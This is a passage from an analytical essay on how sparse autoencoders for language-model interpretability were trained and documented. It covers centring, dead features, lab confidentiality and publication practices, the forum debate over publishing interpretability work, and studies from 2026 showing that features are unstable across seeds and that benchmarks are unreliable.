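A simple remedy is to start the decoder bias at the centre of the activations and subtract it from the input, which removes the fixed part. On ESM3, this cut the share of features dead at the start from 83% to almost none. A centred autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192. Centring also made the number of dead features much less sensitive to the learning rate, which would have saved newcomers some tuning.

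Anthropic recommended centring in 2023 but left it out of its April 2024 recipe. OpenAI kept it, but Simon and colleagues point out that OpenAI said only that it helps training and published no ablation. They add that Anthropic's January 2025 method of setting the encoder biases partly compensates for a nonzero average. A biologist comparing these recipes couldn't have told whether centring was still necessary.

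Ablations wouldn't necessarily have settled whether centring was needed. Centring changed little on the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. If Anthropic's models were similar, a careful ablation in April 2024 would have shown that the step was unnecessary, and protein researchers who trusted that result would have been worse off. They needed to know why centring works and how to tell when it matters, which nobody had worked out yet. Centring also wasn't enough for Evo1, a genomic model, which needed a different kind of preprocessing. After centring, 73% of features were still dead at the start, because nearly all the variation lies in 4 of 4,096 directions.

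Retuning the sparsity is just as hard to avoid. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for the right L0 without knowing the true features, by measuring the average similarity between feature directions. In their toy model, the similarity is lowest at the correct L0. But the method requires a series of autoencoders at different settings, and on one Gemma layer the similarity was lowest across such a broad range that the method ruled out bad values without identifying a best one. Google DeepMind found differences even within a single layer. Resetting worked comparatively better on the neurons, and ghost gradients on the layer's output.

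### What newcomers met in practice

Much of the trouble newcomers describe has little to do with training recipes. Pesjak's *Scaling Monosemanticity on a Small LLaMA (and What Broke Along the Way)* describes training an autoencoder with 65,536 features on a middle layer of Llama 3.2 3B. He found features for medical writing, emotions and programming, and could steer the model with some of them. Strengthening a medical feature, for example, made the model talk more about diagnoses and patients.

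He had to fix many problems to get there. Many features died, and others that seemed sparse fired on commas or line breaks. He spent a lot of time correcting his loss formulas and adjusting the sparsity coefficient, which needed much smaller changes than he had expected. Working code from Anthropic would have helped with both, as would the published note on how Anthropic summed and averaged the two parts of its loss. He concludes that he should have tried TopK or another design earlier. OpenAI had released its TopK code in June 2024, before Llama 3.2 existed, so an alternative was already available when he ran into the limits of the standard design.

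Other problems came from his own bugs. Batch size appeared to have no effect because his validation code ignored the setting and loaded whole files of about 81,000 vectors at a time. He also mentions losing a 48-hour job when the machine silently ran out of memory, and he built monitoring dashboards for later runs. A methods section would not have prevented these failures, but a well-tested shared program might have.

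Pesjak says his first real lesson was to store every activation with the exact token and sentence it came from, because otherwise nobody can check what a feature responds to. He sums up the project by saying that interpretability, after a certain point, becomes "a systems problem". Bricken and colleagues must also have kept track of where activations came from to build their feature browser, but their appendix mostly covers training the autoencoder.

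Newcomers who used public code could still have to fix it and work out what its scores meant. Nanda had released his training program, which he called scrappy, with a warning that it wouldn't run as published. A newcomer who wanted to study compressed models had to fix it first. The reconstruction score then passed 90% within the first 5% of training, which looked suspiciously fast, and about 20% of the features were still almost silent at that stage. The score also looked good on a copy of the model so heavily compressed that its activations were close to noise, because it was a comparison between two bad predictions. Bricken and colleagues had warned in 2023 that such scores make autoencoders look better than they are. The newcomer also saw sudden drops in the score and interpreted them as the autoencoder discovering new groups of features. Bloom had found that resetting features causes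 similar jumps, so at least some of the drops may have come from the training code.

### Is the repeated work good training?

A defender of brief posts could reply that tuning an autoencoder teaches skills that no recipe can teach. There is good evidence for this. Nanda found the shared direction of his rare features only because his replication had so many of them, and Anthropic then proposed an explanation for it. Google DeepMind corrected ghost gradients because they had given disappointing results. Pesjak now checks that his program actually uses a setting before he draws conclusions about it. Newcomers will use these skills again, since every new model needs some retuning.

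The argument is much weaker for details that somebody already knew. Trying one value of K after another, or guessing which bug fixes had made a tip obsolete, teaches little about language models. A student can learn more by removing one part at a time from a working recipe, because any change in the result then has a known cause. When nothing works yet, a wrong coefficient, a misprint and a bug in the data loader can all look the same. Nanda and the Google DeepMind team learned so much from their failures partly because they had the experience to tell these causes apart.

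The accounts also come from people who finished, and those who give up rarely publish what they learned. The post that recommends Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe opens by addressing readers who have "given up" on training such autoencoders, so its author evidently expected that some had.

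## What did laboratories hold back because of competition or confidentiality?

A laboratory may publish an incomplete account of training because its language model is proprietary, its code only runs on company systems, it fears that a rival will publish first, or nobody has time to write everything up. Anthropic has cited confidentiality, but only for facts about its model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that some results weren't worth a paper. I found little evidence about internal code, and the evidence for rivalry is mostly dates.

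### What Anthropic withheld about Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons" and that some of their decisions about the article reflect this. They give three examples: not reporting the model's size, leaving the units off certain plots, and using a simplified tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They don't say which decisions were for safety and which for competition, and the list may not be complete.

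None of the three is a training setting, but hiding a model's size can mean hiding some training details too. Multiplying one activation vector by the encoder and decoder takes about $4DF$ arithmetic operations, where $D$ is the length of the vector and $F$ is the number of features. Training takes roughly three times as many, so a run on $T$ tokens costs about

$$C \approx 12\,D\,F\,T$$

Templeton and colleagues published the number of features in their autoencoders. If they had also published the training compute and the number of training tokens, anyone could have calculated the width of the language model they studied. For example, suppose a company trained 1,048,576 features on 10 billion tokens with $5.15 \times 10^{20}$ operations (these figures are invented). The model's width would be about 4,100, close to that of Llama 3 8B, so readers would guess that the secret model has about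 8 billion parameters. Anthropic doesn't make this argument, but it could explain why the article doesn't give step counts.

Confidentiality can't explain the missing learning rates, because readers couldn't work out $D$ from them or from the exponent of the curve that Templeton and colleagues fitted to them. OpenAI also kept the size of GPT-4 secret, yet its researchers published several scaling rules in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features, so ten times as many features need about 4.5 times as many tokens. The highest learning rate that worked fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

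The basic design of Anthropic's autoencoder wasn't a secret. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside researcher calls it almost identical to what Anthropic and the researcher's own team were using eight months earlier.

### Which models could outsiders study?

Outsiders can't get activations from Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, so they can't train autoencoders on either. They can do more with some of the smaller models:

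| Language model | Can outsiders get its activations? | What the company released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model, 2023 | No | A feature browser |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | No | Example texts for features |
| GPT-2 small, in OpenAI's 2024 work | Yes | Training code, trained autoencoders and a feature viewer |
| GPT-4, 2024 | No | A feature viewer and fitted scaling formulas |

The main result in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) came from an autoencoder trained on GPT-4, but the company released trained autoencoders only for GPT-2 small. Releasing the GPT-4 autoencoder would have revealed the model's width, $D$, because every feature direction has $D$ entries.

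OpenAI did publish a formula for the error of its GPT-4 autoencoders, with all the constants filled in. For $n$ features, of which $k$ are active on each token, the normalised squared error is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\log k - 0.017\log n - 0.042\log k\,\log n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\log k}$$

With 32 active features, this gives a predicted error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 features and about 0.30 for one of 16.8 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can test these predictions. A chart of error against compute is even harder to use, because it expresses compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Readers can see how quickly the error falls but can't convert the compute into GPU hours.

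When OpenAI's team put the reconstructions from its 16-million-feature autoencoder back into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder's recovered loss was 98.2%. The compute comparison shows the loss of quality more clearly, and because it is relative, OpenAI could publish it without revealing anything about the size of its model.

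Anthropic did not release the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. Others could train a similar model on the same public dataset, the Pile, but its neurons would differ from those in Anthropic's model. Protecting a commercial product doesn't explain the decision, because Anthropic had already published the layer's width and a one-layer transformer has almost no commercial value. Google DeepMind later avoided this problem by training its Gemma Scope autoencoders on its own open models.

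### Internal code and lack of time

A DeepMind researcher said in a forum comment that the company generally doesn't publish code and weights because its codebase is completely different from those used outside industry, which makes publishing them a huge hassle. The comment was about DeepMind's research in general, not sparse autoencoders. Anthropic may have had the same difficulty, since by 2024 its team was splitting single autoencoders across several chips, but this is a guess.

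An autoencoder needs only activation vectors as input, so its code can be separate from the language model's. OpenAI's release, for example, includes a sample program that gets GPT-2's activations from TransformerLens, a public library, and then loads the autoencoder. Anthropic could have published a similar small program with its January 2025 recipe without releasing anything about Claude. Somebody would have had to write and check it, though, so it is hard to tell whether dependence on internal code or a shortage of time explains why Anthropic did not.

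There is better evidence that teams didn't think some work was worth writing up in full than that they held it back because of competition or confidentiality. The notice on Anthropic's updates is one example. In another, Lewis Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a set of research snippets by saying they were unsuited to a paper.

In one of its April 2024 notes, Anthropic proposed training features to affect the model's output rarely, as well as to be active on few inputs, and gave a loss function for this. The team had tried the idea only briefly, on a one-layer model, and thought the features looked about as good as its usual ones. It expected to return to the idea, though perhaps not for a few months, and suggested that somebody else might investigate it in the meantime, so it was probably not afraid of being beaten to this result.

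### Did the groups race each other?

On two occasions, research groups seem to have raced to publish. Cunningham and colleagues released their preprint in September 2023, and Anthropic followed with *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. Google DeepMind published Gated autoencoders in April 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May, and OpenAI published its paper 16 days later, on 6 June.

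The timing is only circumstantial evidence of competition. If three groups each picked a publication date at random within one year, all three dates would fall within 66 days of each other (the span from 1 April to 6 June) about 9% of the time. Someone looking back could also have found a cluster in any of several years and among many papers. And the dates weren't independent, because the groups read the same earlier work and used similar methods.

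In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a co-author of the Cunningham preprint explains that both the preprint's team and Anthropic's followed an earlier public report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge in their 2023 work, although the co-author wasn't sure how directly it had inspired Anthropic. The co-author believed that both teams were "pleasantly surprised" to find the other working on similar lines, and regarded the overlap as a form of replication. Anthropic's article covered 90 dictionaries and was too large to have been written as a reply in a few weeks.

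OpenAI didn't start its project in response to *Scaling Monosemanticity* either. Neuronpedia lists an OpenAI autoencoder for GPT-2 small from December 2023, five months before Anthropic's article. OpenAI may still have chosen its release date with Anthropic in mind. It advertised methods that "scale better than existing work", and compared the 7% of features that were dead in its 16-million-feature dictionary with the much higher share in Anthropic's largest dictionary. OpenAI must have added that comparison in the 16 days between the two publications, unless Anthropic had shared the figures early.

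Changes within OpenAI may also explain the publication date. Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, notes that two of the paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company within the previous month. They had led the team behind the project, and the remaining authors thank their colleague David Farhi for supporting the work after they left. A team that has just lost its leaders may want to publish quickly, regardless of what its rivals are doing.

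Researchers at different companies also helped each other. OpenAI's team thanks Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for feedback on an earlier draft of the paper, and Adly Templeton, Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and others for discussions. The acknowledgements aren't dated, but if Bricken saw the draft before 21 May, Anthropic's researchers knew about OpenAI's results before publishing their own.

Anthropic published its April recipe and its scaling-law method before the Sonnet article, and OpenAI used and cited the scaling-law method in its own paper. Anthropic could have waited if it had wanted to keep its training methods from OpenAI. These groups may still have competed over the timing of announcements, but there is no direct evidence that any of them withheld a training detail to stay ahead of another.

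### A third of the field in one company

In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, about a third of them on its own team of 17. It had hired ten people in 2023 and planned to keep growing. The estimate is rough because it comes from a hiring notice, and it leaves out students, part-time researchers and volunteers, groups that included many of the newcomers who needed written advice.

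Having so much of the field on one team affects what gets written down, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. When one member of a 17-person team discovers that a certain setting causes dead features, a message to the other 16 reaches a third of the field's full-time staff. Writing for readers outside the company takes longer because they don't share its code or vocabulary. The people best placed to notice that an explanation is missing a step are also mostly on the team, so they already know the step.

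Researchers take unwritten knowledge with them when they move between groups. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the 2023 preprint, was an author of *Scaling Monosemanticity* by May 2024 and of the January 2025 recipe. Callum McDougall is named on both *Scaling Monosemanticity* and the Google DeepMind snippets that Smith introduced. A group that recruits such a researcher gains years of experience with failed training runs, which newcomers can't get from a web page.

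Concentration also gave Anthropic a reason to be open, because a company short of experienced staff gains something by teaching outsiders its methods. The notice with the estimate invited people who liked the team's work to apply, and an applicant who has already trained a sparse autoencoder is more useful than one who hasn't.

### The safety argument for withholding

Some people argue for withholding interpretability research for reasons other than profit. In 2023, researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, debated on a forum whether publishing such work might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Those who favored caution argued that people who understand a system better can usually improve it more easily. An interpretability result might directly suggest a more powerful design, inspire someone to invent one, or help engineers find faults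 faster.

There was some evidence that interpretability research can inspire work on capabilities. Two papers on improving language models had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads (parts of a model that continue repeated patterns) as a core motivation, and their authors had confirmed this. But the people making the case knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had directly made it more capable, though they thought this might only be because interpretability was still too primitive to be useful. They also warned that nobody can take a result back once it is online, and that a few publications probably account for most of the effect, so several harmless posts don't show that the next one is safe.

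They proposed matching the audience to the risk. A team would first share a risky result privately with a few trusted people, and would publish a safe one widely. They thought a forum post reached fewer people than a preprint, and a preprint fewer than a conference paper, and that forum readers were more likely to care about alignment. On this view, a careful researcher could prefer a forum to a conference because fewer people would read the work there, although posts sometimes go viral.

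The replies varied widely. Nanda thought that researchers should worry more about which projects they choose than about whether to publish, since work that would do harm if published is probably not worth doing. He wanted a large, open field and opposed secrecy, but agreed that it was worth asking whether a result would directly help someone build more capable models. Stephen Casper, another alignment researcher, noted that methods for making networks interpretable often make them perform worse, which lowers the risk. Nate Soares favoured much more caution, and his ideal was a large community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with outsiders. One commenter thought that publishing even Anthropic's Transformer Circuits articles had probably done harm, and another answered that the articles had drawn many people into useful work.

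The argument is a fairly weak reason to withhold autoencoder training methods. A learning rate for a sparse autoencoder doesn't help anyone build a stronger language model. A better autoencoder might help indirectly, by revealing how models work, but published findings would do that more directly. Anthropic published detailed findings about Sonnet, including features related to deception and biological weapons, but left out learning rates. A company guided mainly by this argument would have published the learning rates and withheld the findings. People who argued for caution also described sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into how language models combine concepts.

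### Company rules on publication

Google and OpenAI had both become more guarded about research in general before either published large sparse autoencoders. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relays a Washington Post report, Google decided in 2023 to release AI papers only after it had been able to use the findings in its products. Sutskever, then at OpenAI, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because future AI would be too powerful. A year later he co-authored the sparse autoencoder paper that came with public code. That is consistent with his earlier view, since a tool for inspecting GPT-2 is very different from the plans for a powerful new model.

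Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its rules further in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times investigation in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) cites the same investigation on a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and on researchers often having to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved to be published. Protecting inventions was reportedly not the only motive. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers as saying that the company had held back work that made Google's models look weak, as well as work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's.

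According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defended the changes by saying that the rules prevent wasted effort by telling researchers early what they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

It isn't clear whether an interpretability paper would count as "strategic". A study of features in Gemini, Google's commercial model, seems more likely to qualify than a study of the open Gemma models, and a new way to train autoencoders on open models seems least likely. DeepMind's interpretability team has continued to post its work, including negative results about sparse autoencoders, but these posts can't show what the company held back. The reported rules could explain gaps in the 2023 and 2024 posts only if they were already in force by then.

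By October 2026, AI companies had agreed to let outside evaluators inspect their models, and the argument over confidentiality was about what those evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

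These negotiations don't cover interpretability papers by the companies' own staff, whose employers already control what they publish. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risks. The same conflict can arise in research on the features of a commercial model, as it did when Anthropic left out Sonnet's size. OpenAI's practice of letting evaluators disclose major redactions would be useful in interpretability articles, because a newcomer could then tell whether a missing learning rate was confidential or just forgotten.

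## Would peer-reviewed papers with full methods sections have done better?

Formal papers would probably have included some of the training details missing from the published recipes, though peer review would have delayed publication by months. They couldn't have settled whether the features were real. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that researchers can repeat a fully described training run and still get different features. They also show that some standard tests of autoencoder quality, which come from a peer-reviewed paper, don't track it.

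### The argument over papers and posts

In 2023 David Krueger, a university computer scientist, wrote on a forum that he had urged AI safety researchers outside academia to write up their work for machine learning conferences. They told him that this was a lot of work, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger thought they were missing the chance to reach strangers with useful expertise, and concluded that funders should require grantees to produce work that outsiders can follow. His complaint fits forum posts like Joseph Bloom's on GPT-2 better than Anthropic's articles, because he was not talking about academics or the companies that build large models.

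Krueger also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from competition. Newcomers have to talk to them, and nobody better qualified turns up to make their work obsolete. Others objected that forum posts are free and often easier to read than journal articles. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of the behaviour and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. Work on sparse autoencoders showed some of this effect, since Bloom benefited from advice that his mentor had apparently got from Anthropic's team.

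Several people agreed with Krueger, citing their own experience. One, who had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning research, often found forum research harder to understand than papers. Another had shown forum articles to machine learning researchers, some of whom couldn't judge them because too little was tied to code or mathematics. A third, who writes for both journals and forums, said that writing for peer review requires clearer thinking, and that authors who avoid it can easily mistake duplicated or half-finished work for progress.

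A former neuroscientist who had begun publishing on LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". The commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private but blog posts in public, where everyone can learn from the comments. The thread that traced Bloom's disputed results to the length of his training passages supports this argument.

An alignment researcher who had published no peer-reviewed work on the subject in two years of full-time research was more worried about the time publishing takes. The researcher estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would halve the amount of research done, or worse if it influenced what they worked on. Academic authors also have reasons to oversell results and to split them into too many papers. Peer review doesn't guarantee readers either. The researcher had sometimes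 read a paper closely and then heard from its author that perhaps nobody else had, apart from collaborators and referees.

The best reply was that publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so a paper may be worth writing for the field even when it isn't worth the effort for the researcher. This argument is strongest for training details, which many newcomers need.

The commenter who writes for both journals and forums also recommended a middle course of first posting papers on arXiv without review, and the machine learning researcher liked the idea too. This brings many of the benefits of a paper without the delay of review, though with less feedback. People disagreed about how much work it took. Someone who had recommended arXiv in an earlier post thought that some forum posts needed little more than conversion to a PDF, while others pointed out that arXiv's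 moderators had rejected hasty conversions.

However, posting on arXiv doesn't require anyone to disclose more. Anthropic's 2026 arXiv version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* still omits the learning rates. Authors who write for referees usually have to anticipate questions about such training details, and some conferences require them to answer a list of such questions.

### What a checklist can bring out

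Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, fill in a checklist with yes, no or "not applicable" and a short justification for each answer. The questions most relevant to a training recipe are these:

- Does the paper disclose everything needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not the authors release code?
- Does it provide open access to data and code, with sufficient instructions?
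- Does it specify the training details, including the optimiser, the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them?
- Does it report error bars or other information about statistical significance?
- Does it state the computing resources needed for each experiment?

This list would have made it hard for Bricken and colleagues to overlook the missing learning rate in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Under the guidance on computing resources, authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. That disclosure would have given newcomers some idea of how much tuning the Anthropic team had done.

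The NeurIPS checklist is weaker on code and ablations. NeurIPS won't normally reject a paper just because its authors withhold code. Authors can also limit access to a closed model, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. The checklist has no question about whether the authors removed parts of the recipe one at a time, so a paper could pass with a full list of settings and no evidence about which ones matter.

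*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) includes the whole checklist with answers. Of the 16 answers, ten are yes, three are no, and three are "not applicable". Delisle and Tan answer no on computing resources, although they name the hardware and give some running times. They also answer no on software and data licences, and on the work's effects on society. They deserve credit for admitting these gaps, which they might never have mentioned without the checklist.

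But authors answer the checklist questions themselves. Delisle and Tan answer yes to the question on training details and point to an appendix with their default settings and data splits. Their justification leaves out how they chose the settings, which was part of the question. Referees can challenge an answer like this, but the checklist doesn't require anyone to run the code.

The appendix is still much more complete than anything Anthropic published about training. It gives the equations, starting weights, optimiser settings, learning rate, batch size, number of steps, data and random seeds, and the authors released their code and autoencoders. They also report a bug that overstated L0 by about 6.5%, because their program counted how often each feature fired over 106,496 activation vectors but divided by 100,000. They corrected the reported L0 values and explained how the error had affected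 their choice of features.

An academic format doesn't guarantee a clear account of the training method. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compare autoencoders trained on 5 million to 500 million activation vectors. They write that every run uses a batch size of 2,048, that each selected vector is used once, and that the number of training steps is the same for every amount of data. These statements can't all be literally true. Using each vector once takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million vectors and 244,000 for 500 million. If the smallest run had 2,400 steps, it ended about halfway through the 5,000-step warm-up of the sparsity setting. If it had 244,000, it must have reused its data about 100 times. As with Anthropic's misprints, a reader would have to check the code to find out which happened, but this paper links to its code.

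Sometimes a missing detail turns out not to matter. The Qwen Scope team, which trained a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, removed activation vectors of extreme length before training but didn't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan had to test cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length to find out whether the choice mattered. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the vectors in the layers they tested, and the results were nearly the same.

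### A proposal to keep reviewing after publication

A peer-reviewed paper can have a good methods section and still reach a misleading conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two studies of how a neural network learns group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining two things, such as adding hours on a clock. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues published one explanation in 2023, and Dashiell Stander and colleagues published a conflicting one in 2024. Both papers passed peer review at ICML. Wilson Wu and colleagues later reconciled the two explanations. Each was partly right, but the two teams had used methods that made their results impossible to compare directly.

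Lan and colleagues conclude that the field needs continuous review to complement peer review. They propose a public platform for criticism, failed experiments, repeated studies and partial results, which anyone could comment on or extend at any time. Users would get credit for small contributions, as programmers do on GitHub. Over time, the community would turn the lessons into written guidelines, each with its evidence attached. Software would track which claims depend on which others, and warn people who follow a claim if one of its assumptions turns out to be false.

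Such warnings could have reached people who downloaded Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders. The autoencoders' page still doesn't mention the bug in his ghost gradients. Lan and colleagues also worry that useful results get buried in social media threads and private messages. They cite a 2025 online discussion about sparse autoencoders trained on randomised models, in which Sam Marks wrote, "In fact, this experiment has been done at least 3 times!" Bricken and colleagues had published a version of the experiment in 2023.

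Their proposed guidelines include comparing features with those from random models and checking that the features recur across several training runs. They also describe a hypothetical audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors collect the code, data and seeds, rerun the experiment on new examples and get similar results. But the original researchers measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors compare "urgent" directly with "not urgent", several supposedly important parts of the model have almost no effect, so the study's main claim is wrong even though its results replicated.

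Lan and colleagues answer five likely objections:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| If a method works in practice, nobody needs guidelines. | People still have to define and test what "works" means. |
| Standards are restrictive and put researchers off. | Guidelines should be minimal, and the community should remove arbitrary ones. |
| Good practice is hard to define precisely. | Guidelines can require representative tests without fixing exact thresholds. |
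| The field is too young. | Early drafts will reveal disagreements, and waiting will make the work harder to organise. |
| Methods change too fast. | General approaches last, much as good programming habits outlast particular tools. |

The last two objections apply more strongly to sparse autoencoders than these answers suggest. A guideline based on Anthropic's advice of January 2024 would have been out of date by March. Lan and colleagues want guidelines that people can revise at any time, but they acknowledge that their platform depends on active users and that they haven't recruited any yet. Existing forums already allow continuous comment, and they also depend on active users. The field hasn't agreed on its terms either. Lan and colleagues use "replication" for an exact repeat and "reproduction" for a study under varied conditions, the reverse of the usage here.

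### The same recipe with a different seed

A complete description of the training method lets others repeat it, but they may not find the same features. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, just 30% of the features recurred. To decide whether two features match, researchers usually compare their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common cutoff is 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a match is still very unlikely to be chance.

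Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, like the missing 70%, contribute little individually. Delisle and Tan found an exception when they ranked features by how much worse the language model predicted text with each one set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Four other models showed much the same pattern.

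They traced this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that appear on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the activation vector is (6, 0):

| Features used | Activations | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
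| (1, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 3.75 and 3.75 | 7.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | 5 and 5 | 10 |

All three solutions rebuild the vector exactly. Nothing in a TopK autoencoder with room for 64 active features favors one over another, so the result depends on the seed. The example also shows why these features look so important. In the last row, setting the first feature to zero leaves (3, −4), with a large error in a direction that should have been empty. In four of the models, that kind of error accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage from removing a top feature.

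The original loss from 2023 does have a preference, because it penalises the sum of the activations. Delisle and Tan compared several designs by the share of their 50 most important features that recurred across seeds:

| Language model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with the 2023 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 98.5% |
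| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 97% |

The usual comparison of L0 and reconstruction error can't reveal this weakness in the newer designs. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the sum of activations to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error changed by less than 1%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards had a similar effect in the affected models. Someone with only a complete list of settings would not have thought of either remedy, because nobody had yet diagnosed the problem. Removing the direction fixed only the top of the ranking, and across whole dictionaries the share of recurring features stayed between 44% and 68%.

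The dominant direction also distorts reconstruction scores. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{error elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w_1}$$

where both errors are fractions of the variance concerned. If $w_1$ is 0.99, a reported error of 0.2% means that 20% of everything else is missing. On Qwen-2.5-7B the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance and missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Two groups could train from the same recipe, agree on 99.96%, and both think that they had captured nearly everything.

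### More data helps, up to a point

Ghosh and colleagues asked whether more training data makes features more consistent. They trained four types of autoencoder on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors, and compared the results with autoencoders trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the 500-million level with a tenth of the data or less. The features took much longer to settle. To count a feature as shared, the authors required its encoder and decoder vectors to pick the same partner in the larger run, each with a similarity above 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

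| Training vectors | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Picking the same partner for a feature means little by itself. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words, especially ones about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a very similar pair, both features responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

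The 28.9% and Paulo and Belrose's 30% probably measure different things, despite being close. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. Positions are arbitrary, so this would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, agreement was easier to reach than it would be for an independent group using its own seed.

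Ghosh and colleagues also work out when a run on part of the data should eventually find the same features as a run on all of it. Both runs must have the same objective, the data must be representative, training must get close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features, apart from their order. The (6, 0) example breaks the last condition for TopK because several sets of features are equally good. Neither more data nor a more careful description of the training can single out one of those sets.

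### Can the tests be trusted?

Features that recur could still be meaningless. If someone published the seed and code for a random autoencoder, every reader could regenerate exactly the same features, though training had found none of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with baselines that use random features. According to Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), they report that the baselines did as well as the trained autoencoders on automated interpretability, on detecting known concepts with a few features, and on editing the model's behaviour. Either training adds less than people thought, or these tests are too easy to show what it adds. A methods section can let others repeat the training without making the features stable or the claims about them true.

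Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. He first tested the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The most stable scores varied by about 0.2%. The least stable came from targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which measures whether deleting the features tied to one category, such as a profession, disrupts recognition of that category but not others. With 50 features deleted, the TPP score averaged 0.094 and varied by 23%. Two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the average score itself, for the difference to be reliable.

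Next, Chanin tested four very different autoencoders repeatedly during training. With 500 features deleted, scores on TPP and a related measure, spurious correlation removal (SCR), got worse as training went on. Taken literally, these scores would rank an untrained autoencoder above a trained one.

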